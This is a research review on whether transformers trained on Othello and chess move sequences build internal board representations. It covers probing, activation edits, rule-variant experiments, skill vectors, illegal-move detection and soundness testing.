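Heuristics don't rule out a world model, because they can be how the network computes its board. When neuron 421 fires, it changes the encoded board, and the pattern neurons in later layers respond to what is on the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites the work of Lin and colleagues as evidence for "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model, but that conclusion doesn't follow. Heuristics do give a reason to doubt that the board will be right in unusual positions,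 and researchers can test that without examining the network's internals.

### Different histories, same position

In a game like Othello, the position, including whose turn it is, determines which continuations are legal and when a player must pass. Vafa and colleagues (2024) based two tests on this fact, which are easiest to follow in a simpler game. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each of which holds three, until the board is full. A move is legal if the column has room.

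The histories "1, 2" and "2, 1" both leave one disc in each of the first two columns, so the same continuations are legal after both. The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after each history.

The distinction test compares histories that lead to different positions, such as "1, 1" and "1, 2". Every column is a legal next move after either history. But column 1 has room for one more disc after "1, 1" and two more after "1, 2", so playing column 1 twice is legal only after "1, 2". Recall is the share of such continuations that the network accepts after the history that allows them and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct.

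A model that gives each column a probability of 1/7 in every position passes the compression test, but its distinction recall is zero. With 1,000 rows instead of three, the same model would pick a legal next move in more than 99% of positions. Checking one move at a time can therefore fail to show that a model doesn't track the board at all.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games. In the compression test, they sampled 30 continuations of one history and counted a failure if any move in them had a probability below 1% when the same continuation followed the other history.

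| | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

They also let both networks play out games while replacing some of their moves with other legal moves chosen at random. The next table gives the share of games that stayed legal to the end.

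| Chance of replacing each move | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |

Results were similar when the replacement was always the legal move that the network had rated least likely.

The championship network's compression score of zero may be partly an artifact of the test. Experts avoid bad moves, so a good predictor of expert games should give many legal moves a probability near or below the 1% threshold, and a slight difference between two histories can push a move across it. The network's failures after moves were replaced are harder to attribute to the test, because it then only had to choose one legal move per turn. It's unclear whether the championship network did worse because of the type of game or because it had far fewer games to learn from.

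The network trained on random games, the kind Lin and colleagues analysed, passes these tests almost perfectly. Any heuristics it contains therefore together produce consistent behaviour, at least in positions that legal play can reach.

Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether Othello training makes a network use the board for new tasks. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small set of labelled games, and checked its predictions on other games. If the network generalises from the board, two move sequences that lead to the same board should get the same label. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.703, while one without that pretraining scored 0.708. The pretrained transformer was also worse at giving different boards different labels (0.624 against 0.843), and it tended to give the same label to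 boards that have the same legal moves.

These results are compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT. A network can use its representation of the board to find legal moves and have no particular tendency to use it for anything else. Further training on a few examples might instead pick up other information in the network's activations, such as the latest move. The networks in this experiment may also have been weaker than Othello-GPT. The paper reports in one place that about 90% of their top predictions were legal, and in another that nearly 100% were.

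### The illegal moves that remain

Othello-GPT still makes some illegal moves. Cao and colleagues divide these into moves onto an occupied square, moves onto an empty square that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. According to their appendix, the 7.1% illegal-move probability they report for move 58 is the chance that at least one illegal move has occurred by then, or roughly 0.13% per move. When they generated 1,000 games by sampling from the network's predictions, 115 (11.5%) contained an illegal move. This is more than 7.1%, probably in part because their probability curve excludes each game after its first illegal move.

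They then tried to detect illegal moves from the activations after layer 5, using legal games in which they had replaced one move with an illegal one. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen illegal move higher than a randomly chosen legal one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. A linear probe trained on labelled examples reached 0.94.

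A second detector needs only legal games for calibration. It measures how far the activation vector moves between consecutive positions:

step length = ‖activations at this move − activations at the previous move‖

It compares each step with the usual length at that stage of a legal game. A move gets a high score if the steps from that move on are unusually short compared with those just before it. The AUROC was about 0.68 overall, 0.76 for moves that trap nothing and 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. Cao and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a weighted sum of a small share of the directions in a large learned dictionary. Measuring the steps between these lists of weights, instead of between activations, raised the overall AUROC to at most about 0.75.

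An AUROC of 0.68 is too low for practical use. At the threshold that Cao and colleagues chose, the detector flagged 66% of illegal moves but also 32% of legal ones. If about 0.2% of moves are illegal, as in the sampled games, fewer than one in 200 flagged moves would be illegal. Because the researchers inserted the illegal moves themselves, the experiment shows that activations respond to an illegal move in the input, but not why the network sometimes produces one.

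### What counts as a world model

Part of the dispute over Othello-GPT is about whether "world model" refers to something inside a network or to how the network behaves. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use the first sense. They say a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can turn its activations into a simplified description of the state of the world. To exclude trivial cases, they also require that no equally simple function can get the same description from the input or the output. They call a world model that meets these conditions "learned" and "emergent", and also "causal" if the network's output depends on it.

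Othello-GPT approximately meets all these conditions. Simple summaries of the move list don't record which discs were flipped, but probes can recover this from the activations. The output doesn't determine the board, because different boards can have the same legal moves. Editing the encoded board changes the model's predictions.

Under Vafa and colleagues' 2024 behavioural definition, a model recovers a game if, after every history, it accepts exactly the legal continuations. A model can meet either of the two definitions and fail the other. A program that looks up every tic-tac-toe history in a table would meet the behavioural definition, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say it would be unhelpful to credit it with a model of the game. The championship network fails the behavioural tests badly, yet nonlinear probes can read most of the board from it.

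Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also allow that a network may have a world model and still rely partly on brittle heuristics, so that the world model explains only some of its behaviour. The evidence on Othello-GPT fits this mixture better than it fits a world model or heuristics alone.

Their definition covers only the current state of the world and doesn't require a network to represent what an action would do. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that Othello-GPT has learned an internal model of the game's rules as well as the board. The pattern neurons are evidence that it has learned the rule about legal moves. The evidence that it has learned the rule about flipping discs is weaker, because the known parts of that computation are approximate copying and a neuron that sometimes misfires.

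The term "understanding" is even more contentious. Beckmann and Queloz count Othello-GPT's tracking of the board as understanding the state of the world, which they distinguish from understanding a principle. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that the Othello results support the view that language models build world models and, to some extent, understand the world. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) accepts that the network represents the board and uses that representation, and asks what further claims this justifies.

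Wu imagines two systems with the same map of six locations and the same method for finding routes. Both can answer any question about the map, including new ones. Each then receives reports on all 15 possible connections between six locations in a different place. One builds a new map from the reports, but the other cannot and keeps its old one. No test on the original map would have revealed this difference.

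By the same reasoning, Othello-GPT's success at Othello doesn't show that the trained network, with its weights fixed, could work out the rules of another game from example moves in its input. Training did produce a board representation from move lists alone, but Wu argues that this is evidence about the training process.

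## What happens when the rules of Othello change

Training the same kind of network on a slightly different game should reveal whether Othello-GPT has an editable board because of something particular to Othello. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained transformers of Othello-GPT's size on standard Othello and three simpler versions. They kept the architecture, training procedure and number of games (18 million) the same, so differences between the networks should come from the rules.

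The simpler versions change where discs may go, what happens to trapped discs, or both. Under neighbour placement, players may use any empty square that touches one of their own discs, including diagonally. One version combines this rule with the usual flipping, but each move flips an average of only 0.27 discs, compared with 2.2 in standard Othello. Another has neighbour placement and no flips, so every disc keeps its colour. The last keeps standard placement, but trapped discs don't flip.

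All four networks learned their games almost perfectly, with a loss within 1% of the lowest possible.

### Readable boards that resist editing

Brodjian and colleagues took positions after 20 moves, changed the colour of one disc in the encoded board, and checked whether the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. They scored 1,000 such edits per game with an Edit Index:

Edit Index = (distance from old answer − distance from new answer) / (distance from old answer + distance from new answer)

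The old answer is the correct prediction for the original board, and the new answer is the correct prediction for the altered one. The distances cover only squares where the edit changes whether a move is legal. The index is +1 if the prediction matches the new answer and −1 if it matches the old one. Suppose an edit adds a tenth legal move, whose probability should rise from 0 to 0.1. If it rises to 0.09, the index is (0.09 − 0.01) / 0.10 = +0.8. If it rises only to 0.02, the index is −0.6.

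An edit could change the right squares but ruin the rest of the prediction, so a second measure, Edit Fidelity, gives the fraction by which the edit reduces the error over all squares. Brodjian and colleagues count a method as successful if its index is at least +0.4 and its fidelity is at least 0.25.

They compared three ways of editing. The linear-probe edit changes the activations at one layer just enough for a linear probe to decode the altered board, or by some multiple of that amount. The gradient edit is Li and colleagues' original method, which follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe and repeats the edit at later layers. The inverse map is a small network that does the reverse of a probe, producing an activation vector from a board. Its output for the altered board replaces the whole vector at one layer. It is trained only on ordinary boards and their activations, not on edits.

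Each probe score in the table is the share of errors that a linear probe avoids, compared with always guessing each square's most common content. The other columns give the Edit Index.

| Game | Probe on network | Probe on move list | Linear-probe edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | 0.792 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Neighbour placement, flips | 0.947 | 0.888 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
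| Neighbour placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Unedited predictions scored between −0.93 and −0.98, so an index near −0.95 means the edit had almost no effect. In those cases, any edit strong enough to have more effect made the overall prediction worse than no edit did.

The probe scores don't indicate whether edits will work, and the only perfect score came from the game in which every edit failed. Without flips, a disc always has the colour of the player who placed it, so a linear probe can recover the board from the list of moves about as well as from the network. High probe scores in the no-flip games are therefore not evidence that the network has computed anything. Hazineh and colleagues had already found boards that probes could read but edits couldn't change, but those were in the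 last layers of a network or in single-layer networks, whereas here the architecture is the same and only the game differs.

The intermediate values are less certain than the extremes. Across three random seeds, the index for the linear-probe edit had a standard deviation of 0.25 in the game with neighbour placement and flips, and 0.20 in the one without flips. Most of this variation came from the choice of edit strength, which differed between seeds. For every method that succeeded, the standard deviation was below 0.04.

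The simplest games gave the least editable boards. Anyone worried that simple tasks produce unusually clean mechanisms would have expected the opposite. But a board can be hard to edit even if the mechanism is clean, because the network may be using a tidy method that doesn't involve the colours of individual discs.

### What a network has to remember

In the game with standard placement and no flips, colour is redundant because a disc's square determines its colour. The four starting discs form a small checkerboard, and every later disc extends that pattern. Squares on a diagonal all have the same colour in the pattern, so nobody can trap anything diagonally. Colours alternate along rows and columns, so a player can trap only one disc in each direction, and the new disc lands two squares from one of the player's own, on a square of the same colour. Black's first disc, for example, traps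 one white disc against a black one and lands on a black square.

A network can therefore find the legal moves from whose turn it is and which squares are occupied, without using the colour of any disc. An empty square of the mover's colour is legal if the next two squares in some direction along its row or column both have discs. If a researcher edits one disc from black to white, the simulator's rules still determine which moves should be legal. But the network's training games never included a disc on a square of the wrong colour, so it had no way to learn what should follow, and it is unsurprising that all three methods failed.

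Brodjian and colleagues explain their results with a concept from computational mechanics, a theory of how much of the past a predictor needs. Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* (2001) groups two histories into the same causal state if they give every possible future the same probability:

P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2)

The causal state is the smallest summary of the past that allows the best possible prediction. The simulator's state is always sufficient for that prediction, but a smaller summary may be sufficient too. Brodjian and colleagues hypothesise that when the rules are complicated, few summaries other than the board are sufficient, while simpler rules permit summaries that omit some of the board's information.

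In the game with neighbour placement and no flips, legal moves depend on colour, but such a summary needs only whose turn it is and two facts about each empty square: whether it touches a black disc and whether it touches a white one. When Black plays, the empty squares around the new disc now touch a black disc, and nothing else needs updating except whose turn it is. A network could predict the whole game without keeping the colour of any particular disc. This would not work with flips, because they depend on the colours of whole lines of discs.

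Changing one disc's encoded colour would have no effect on a network that used these facts unless the facts about the surrounding squares changed too. This behaviour would fit the failure of edits based on probes, although Brodjian and colleagues didn't look for such facts in the activations. It would also fit the inverse map's partial success, since replacing the whole vector changes everything that normally accompanies a board. When they fitted the inverse map only to positions after move 20, its index for changing a single disc rose from −0.03 to +0.86. That map also worked a few moves earlier or later if the same player was about to move, but failed on the other player's turn.

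Another possible explanation is that no legal game could produce the edited boards. With no flips, the number of moves determines how many discs each colour has, so recolouring one disc makes the board impossible. But the single-move inverse map succeeded on such boards, and in standard Othello the edits worked about equally well whether or not the altered board was reachable.

The hypothesis has a weakness as an account of these networks. The causal states of the checkerboard game are hardly coarser than its boards, because histories that fill the same squares also produce the same colours. The network therefore doesn't need to represent colour separately from position, but that isn't quite the same as needing only a smaller summary of the board.

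The other weakness is that a transformer can reread the whole move list at every step, so it doesn't have to store everything that later predictions will need. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that training a standard transformer only to predict the next token doesn't guarantee a sufficient summary of the past, and proposes also training the network to predict its own next internal state. To predict only the next move, an Othello network could group together all boards that have the same legal moves. Some evidence suggests that networks tend to do this even in standard Othello. Vafa and colleagues (2025) further trained a network with a different architecture, called Mamba, to output the board, and its incorrect boards often had exactly the right legal moves.

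A network trained on standard Othello probably builds a board because flips make the legal moves hard to work out without one. In standard Othello, the inverse map succeeded only after the fourth and fifth of the eight layers. Preventing the last two layers from reading earlier positions hardly affected the network's loss, but doing the same from the fifth layer on increased it by at least 0.258, or about 13%. The network seems to assemble the board by the middle layers and then compute the legal moves from it. This agrees with Baldwin's finding that replacing the whole vector worked best after the middle layers.

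### A test with moving discs

Brodjian and colleagues also built Rayworld, in which two discs move across a flat area at constant speed and the network receives only a one-dimensional strip of pixels per frame. Linear probes explained 87% of the variance in the discs' positions and velocities. But moving a disc with a linear-probe edit scored −0.10, while moving it with the inverse map scored +0.59. The network appears to shift the recent frames along and gradually refine a prediction of the next one, without relying on the discs' coordinates. Passing the third layer's activations straight to the output produced a rough version of the next frame.

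They used this environment to test the hypothesis about causal states. Barnett and Crutchfield had extended the definition of causal states to processes with outside inputs in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014). Under their definition, two histories are equivalent only if they predict the same future under every possible input. A causal state must therefore contain more information about the history when more inputs are possible.

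In the test, each frame came from a new viewpoint, which the network received only after it had processed the previous frame. It then had to predict the new frame using only the result of that processing. With eight pixels per frame, the index for the linear-probe edit rose from +0.21 to +0.55. When the network could reread earlier frames after receiving the viewpoint, the index was −0.79. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because it predicted both the gain and its disappearance. But with 128 pixels per frame, the index rose only to +0.20, which doesn't count as success. The Othello experiments include no comparable test that keeps the game the same and changes only the pressure to keep a full board.

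### One network for two games

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) studied whether a network trained on two games builds one internal board or two. They trained eight-layer transformers on equal mixtures of standard Othello and a variant. In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip, so the rules differ from standard Othello only when the line has three or more discs. DelFlank uses neighbour placement and a different starting position, and removes trapped discs from the board instead of flipping them. Iago is standard Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

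To compare the board representations, Chawla and colleagues trained separate linear probes for each game and measured the cosine similarity of matching directions, such as the two for "mine on C3". Unrelated directions have a similarity of about 0. For standard Othello and NoMidFlip, the similarity was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For DelFlank it was about 0.67, but rose above 0.90 in most layers after they rotated one set of directions to fit the other as closely as possible. A flexible enough rotation can make even random directions look similar, so the rotated figures should be compared with the 0.68 that random directions reached.

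For Iago, the similarity between the probes rose from only 0.03 before rotation to 0.98 after it. Chawla and colleagues then fitted a single rotation to the network's activations, pooled over all layers. They gave the network a game in the standard vocabulary, rotated its activations at one layer, and let it continue. When they did this at any layer but the last, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. This is stronger evidence than the similarity of the probes that the two encodings have the same structure, because the later layers had to use the rotated activations. But since the encodings' directions were unrelated before rotation, the network seems to keep two matching copies of the board rather than one that serves both vocabularies.

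Chawla and colleagues also edited discs for the games with different rules, using the probe from one game while the network played the other. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the matching probe, even for standard Othello and DelFlank.

### How the network chooses between rules

A list of moves can be legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to a different board in each. The best prediction of the next move then weights each game's legal moves by how likely that game is. Chawla and colleagues trained probes to read this likelihood from the network. After each of the first four layers, the probes did no better than one trained directly on the move list. From the fifth layer on, they were about 90% accurate.

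To test whether the network uses this information, Chawla and colleagues added a vector pointing from "standard Othello" towards "NoMidFlip". At the fifth layer, this significantly increased the probability of moves that are legal in NoMidFlip, while at other layers it had little effect. It barely changed how well probes could read the NoMidFlip board in later layers. The network therefore seems to change which rules it follows without changing how it represents the board, and the researchers leave open how this fits with their other results. By the last layer, the probe directions for the two games differed most on the squares most likely to differ between the games.

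With DelFlank the choice happens earlier. Its games branch so widely that only about 19 of 20 million random ones would still be legal in standard Othello after ten moves. A network that sees a longer sequence legal in both games should therefore treat it as standard Othello, and this one did. On such sequences, probes read the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Pushing the network towards DelFlank at the first layer raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%, whereas pushing at the fifth layer had essentially no effect on its moves.

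Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, so it is unclear how far the choice of layer depends on the random seed.

### Whether the two studies conflict

DelFlank uses neighbour placement, and its board is editable. In Brodjian and colleagues' experiments, however, switching to neighbour placement was enough to stop the linear-probe edit from succeeding. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this apparent contradiction.

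Removing trapped discs makes DelFlank harder to summarise than the game with neighbour placement and no flips. A removal changes which discs surround an empty square and reopens squares for play, so the network can't just record which colours each empty square touches. If complicated rules force a network to track the board, a DelFlank network's board representation should be relatively easy to edit. The DelFlank edits that used standard Othello's probes also took place in a network that had trained on standard Othello and may have reused the board representation it learned there, whereas Brodjian and colleagues trained each network on only one game.

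The edits also differed. Chawla and colleagues added a vector of fixed strength at all eight layers, and they erased discs as well as flipping them. Brodjian and colleagues only flipped discs, and their linear-probe edit changed a single layer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg argue that controlling a world model may require changes at several layers, because a network can build and use it gradually. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the gradient edit also changes several layers and did worse than the linear-probe edit in the game with neighbour placement and flips.

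The same edit can succeed by one study's measure and fail by the other's. Chawla and colleagues counted errors among the network's top predictions, as earlier work on Othello-GPT had done. Suppose an edit should make a tenth move legal and give it a probability of 0.1, but raises its probability only to 0.04. If all illegal moves remain close to zero, the ten most probable moves are the ten legal ones, so the error count is zero. But the Edit Index is (0.04 − 0.06) / 0.10 = −0.2, which counts as a failure.

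The studies therefore neither contradict nor confirm each other. The most useful next experiment would be to train a network on DelFlank alone and score its edits with the Edit Index. If the edits succeeded, neighbour placement alone could not be what makes a board hard to edit. If the edits failed, the most likely explanations for MetaOthello's result would be its more lenient measure, its different edits or the presence of standard Othello in the training data.

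## Chess models, board probes and illegal moves

Othello has one kind of piece, and discs stay where players put them. Chess has six kinds, in two colors, that move in different ways, so a square has 13 possible contents instead of three. A move that leaves the player's own king under attack is illegal, however far away the attacker is. The position of the pieces doesn't always determine which moves are legal, because a player may castle (move king and rook together) only if neither piece has moved before. Chess websites also have millions of games between people trying to win, far more than the championship games available for Othello.

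### Prompts that test for the board

UCI notation, which writes a chess move as its starting square followed by its destination, lets researchers check, without training a probe, whether a model keeps track of the pieces. A bishop's move from f1 to b5 is "f1b5". In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) used this notation, made each square a token, and trained 12-layer transformers from scratch to predict the next token.

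Suppose a game starts e2e4, e7e5, g1f3, b8c6, d2d4, h7h6, and the researcher then adds only "f1". White's bishop on f1 can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the model predicts g1, it probably represents the wrong piece on f1, because bishops move diagonally. If it predicts g2, it probably fails to represent the white pawn there.

These prompts also depend on the rules of movement. Toshniwal and colleagues inserted a letter for the piece type before some of the training moves so that they could test directly whether the model knew a piece's location. A prompt could then end with "N", for knight, and a correct model would continue with f3 or b1, where White's knights are. The table gives accuracy 51 to 100 moves into unseen games.

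| Training games | Finds a piece of the given type | Legal destination, piece that moved next | Legal destination, another piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 91.3% | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| 50,000 | 98.2% | 92.9% | 85.8% |
| 200,000 | 100.0% | 97.7% | 91.9% |

When trained on enough games, the model nearly always finds the pieces. It does worse on moves for pieces that the player chose not to move, probably because many of those moves are bad and rarely occur in real games. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) turns the same idea into a benchmark of 10 million games, in which networks must reconstruct the exact board from the moves.

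### Deleting a piece from the encoded board

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether two chess-playing models represent the board internally. The training data were 16 million games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as the championship Othello games. One model had eight layers and 25 million weights, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. Both read ordinary chess notation one character at a time, as in "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". This notation names the piece and its destination but usually not its starting square, so the model has to work out which knight can reach f3.

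The smaller model's moves were legal 99.6% of the time and the larger one's 99.8%. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.1% of squares in the smaller model and 99.6% in the larger one, compared with about 75% in untrained networks. Karvonen used separate probes for White's and Black's turns, following the mine/theirs encoding in Othello. The probes worked best after layer 6 of the smaller model and layer 12 of the larger one.

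To test whether the models use this board, Karvonen picked a piece the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" at several layers. This should delete the pawn from the encoded board. Karvonen then sampled five moves from the model in each position and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. Over 5,000 positions, the edit raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0% for the larger model and from 41.0% to 90.4% for the smaller one.

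An edit could pass this test just by making the model less likely to move that piece. But only 85.4% of the larger model's moves after the edit were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% must have been legal only because the piece was gone, as when a queen moves to the removed piece's square. The edits were not perfectly targeted, since deleting the c2 pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

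These results make it more likely that the championship Othello network did poorly because it had too little data rather than because people chose the moves. They don't settle the question, because chess and Othello differ in many other ways.

### The skill vector

Estimating how good the players are can help a model predict real games. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win. Karvonen trained a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe was 90.5% accurate on the larger model and 69.3% on an untrained one.

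Karvonen then turned this information into a vector that could change how well the models played:

skill vector = average activations in strong players' games − average activations in weak players' games

Each average covers turns 25 to 35 of 2,000 games. Karvonen added or subtracted the vector from the models' activations while they played 5,000 games against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, rated about 1300. The table gives win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

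| Model and start of game | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The largest improvement, by a factor of 2.6, occurred in the larger model after 20 random moves. From a normal start, the same model gained 2.7 percentage points. Karvonen suggests that the model treats random moves as a sign of weak players and predicts more weak play. The skill probe supports this, because it classified 99.4% of games with random moves as low-skill. If so, the vector restores ability that the model already had but was not using. Both gains are the best that Karvonen found after trying several vector strengths and sets of layers.

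### Soundness

A model that plays legally in ordinary games may still fail in unusual ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a model sound if its prediction is legal after every legal sequence of moves:

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s that has a legal continuation

Here m(s) is the model's prediction and W(s) is the set of legal continuations. A single illegal prediction proves that a model is unsound. Soundness is less demanding than Vafa and colleagues' definition of recovering a game, because a sound model may fail to predict many legal moves as long as it never predicts an illegal one.

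Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models with 86 million weights each on games in UCI notation, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Half the models learned to predict the next token, and the other half learned to spread probability evenly over all legal continuations. In each half, they trained some models jointly with a board probe. With the three largest sets of games, between 99.75% and 99.98% of the models' moves in unseen games were legal.

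Those rates are for positions from typical games. To find positions where the model does worse, Balogh and Jelasity built an opponent that plays White and makes only legal moves. For each possible move, the opponent checks the probability the model would give to the model's most likely illegal reply, then plays the move that makes this probability highest. The opponent succeeds if the model's top prediction is illegal at any point in the game. Each of the 1,000 games starts with ten moves from the model's training data.

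A slightly stronger version adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies. The table compares this version with an opponent that plays random legal moves, and covers only the models trained without a board probe.

| Training games | Usual training: random opponent | Usual training: error-seeking opponent | All-legal-moves training: random opponent | All-legal-moves training: error-seeking opponent |
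|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 99.4% | 87.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality human | 82.3% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| 8 million engine | 14.9% | 64.4% | 91.3% | 98.5% |
| 16 million human (Lichess) | 10.7% | 48.1% | 91.4% | 95.1% |

None of the 24 models was sound, and the error-seeking opponent succeeded in over 90% of games against 20 of them. The opponent also succeeds if the model falsely predicts that the game is over, which breaks the rules but differs from playing an illegal move. When the original opponent played the usual model trained on 10 million random games, 50.2% of games ended in this false prediction and 44.5% in an illegal move.

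Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello network trained on random games kept playing legally even when they forced its least likely legal moves. In chess, however, the usual model trained on 10 million random games made errors in 51.6% of games against an opponent that chose the legal moves to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

### Unfamiliar openings and long games

The usual models trained on many human or engine games look much more robust than the rest. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that these models simply steer towards familiar positions, because they concentrate their probability on a few good moves. Shorter games may also give them fewer chances to fail. Against the random opponent, the Lichess model's games averaged 50 moves, compared with 107 for the model trained on 10 million random games, presumably because the Lichess model often won quickly.

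To avoid familiar positions, Balogh and Jelasity started games with random legal moves that were not in the training set. The original error-seeking opponent's success rate against the Lichess model rose from about 39% of games after normal openings to 66.7% after 20 random moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. Some of the model's apparent soundness therefore came from playing from familiar positions. Karvonen's models also played much worse after random openings, so it would be worth testing whether a skill vector reduces illegal moves too.

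No training game was longer than 150 moves. Beyond that length many models suddenly became very unreliable, especially those trained on large datasets to predict all legal moves. These models don't favor winning moves, so their games run long. Games between the Lichess version and the random opponent averaged 132 moves, not counting the opening. Many of the high figures on the right of the table may therefore come from games that ran past 150 moves.

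Balogh and Jelasity take the sudden failures as a sign that the models don't use an abstract board that works at any length. A simpler explanation is that their networks, like GPT-2, learn a separate vector for each position in the sequence. They never learn to use the vectors for positions that no training game reaches, so a network could track the board perfectly for 150 moves and then fail because of those vectors.

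### Whether the models use the boards that probes read

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the probed board has no causal role in predicting the next move, which seems to contradict Karvonen's edits. They built another opponent that chose moves to make the board probe as inaccurate as possible. Against the usual model trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 54.1% of games, fewer than the random opponent. Training a probe together with the network made the probe almost perfect on the large datasets but hardly affected soundness. They also found that the change to the final activations that would improve the board reading was almost at right angles to the change that would improve the next-token prediction.

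All of these probes read the last layer, so, as in the one-layer Othello networks, no later layer can use a changed board representation. Karvonen's edits to a single layer of the eight-layer model show how much the later layers matter.

| Edited layer | Moves legal without the deleted piece | Change from no edit (41.0%), in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
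| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

Edits to this model's board representation worked well at the fifth layer but failed at the last, so a test of only the last layer would have wrongly suggested that the model doesn't use that representation. In standard Othello, Brodjian and colleagues likewise found that edits failed from the sixth of eight layers on.

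The choice of layer accounts for most of the conflict. If the network has finished using the board by the last layer, the directions for the board and the next token need not align there, and two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Joint training may only have trained the network to output a board at the end, without changing how it chooses moves.

One result is harder to explain this way. When the opponent that targeted the probe forced an illegal move from the usual Lichess model, the move was also illegal on the probe's board in about 81% of cases. The network contained enough correct information to rule the move out but predicted it anyway. This contradicts Karvonen only if using a board guarantees legal moves, and a network may represent the board correctly but misapply the rules. Common errors in every model included moving a piece that was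 blocked or could not move because of a check, which can happen even when the network represents every piece's position correctly.

The probes also differed in their labels. Balogh and Jelasity labelled pieces as white or black regardless of whose turn it was, a labelling with which linear probes had failed in Othello. Their probe on the usual Lichess model got 97.0% of squares right, but only 91.8% when they excluded correctly identified empty squares. Either the labels or the layer could be responsible. The notations differed too. Karvonen's notation names the piece that moves, while a model reading UCI has to keep track of what was on the starting square. Neither study varied the notation, so its effect is unknown. Repeating Karvonen's edits in the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's models would be the most direct way to resolve the disagreement.

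### Look-ahead in networks that see the board

A model can predict an illegal move because it has lost track of the position or because it hasn't learned the rules well enough. Giving a network the position directly removes the first problem. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million weights to choose a move from a written description of the current board. All its moves were legal in 1,000 ordinary test positions, and about 97% were legal with the pieces' starting places shuffled. In extreme positions with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% were legal. The tests didn't use an error-seeking opponent, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with results from tests that did, but they suggest that tracking the position is a large part of the difficulty for models that see only moves.

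Researchers have also asked whether networks given the board position compute future moves before choosing one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network that proposes moves for the engine Leela Chess Zero. Each of its 64 tokens represents one square of the board, and its input includes the piece on each square. On puzzles that the network solved, a probe predicted with 92% accuracy the move the player would make after the opponent's reply. One attention head often carried information from the destination square of that later move to the destination square of the immediate move.

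A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off Leela's preferred move after each layer by skipping the later layers. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which some middle layer preferred the winning move but the final output didn't. The look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles. A probe predicted the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and blocking the attention head's link between the two squares often made the winning move less likely.

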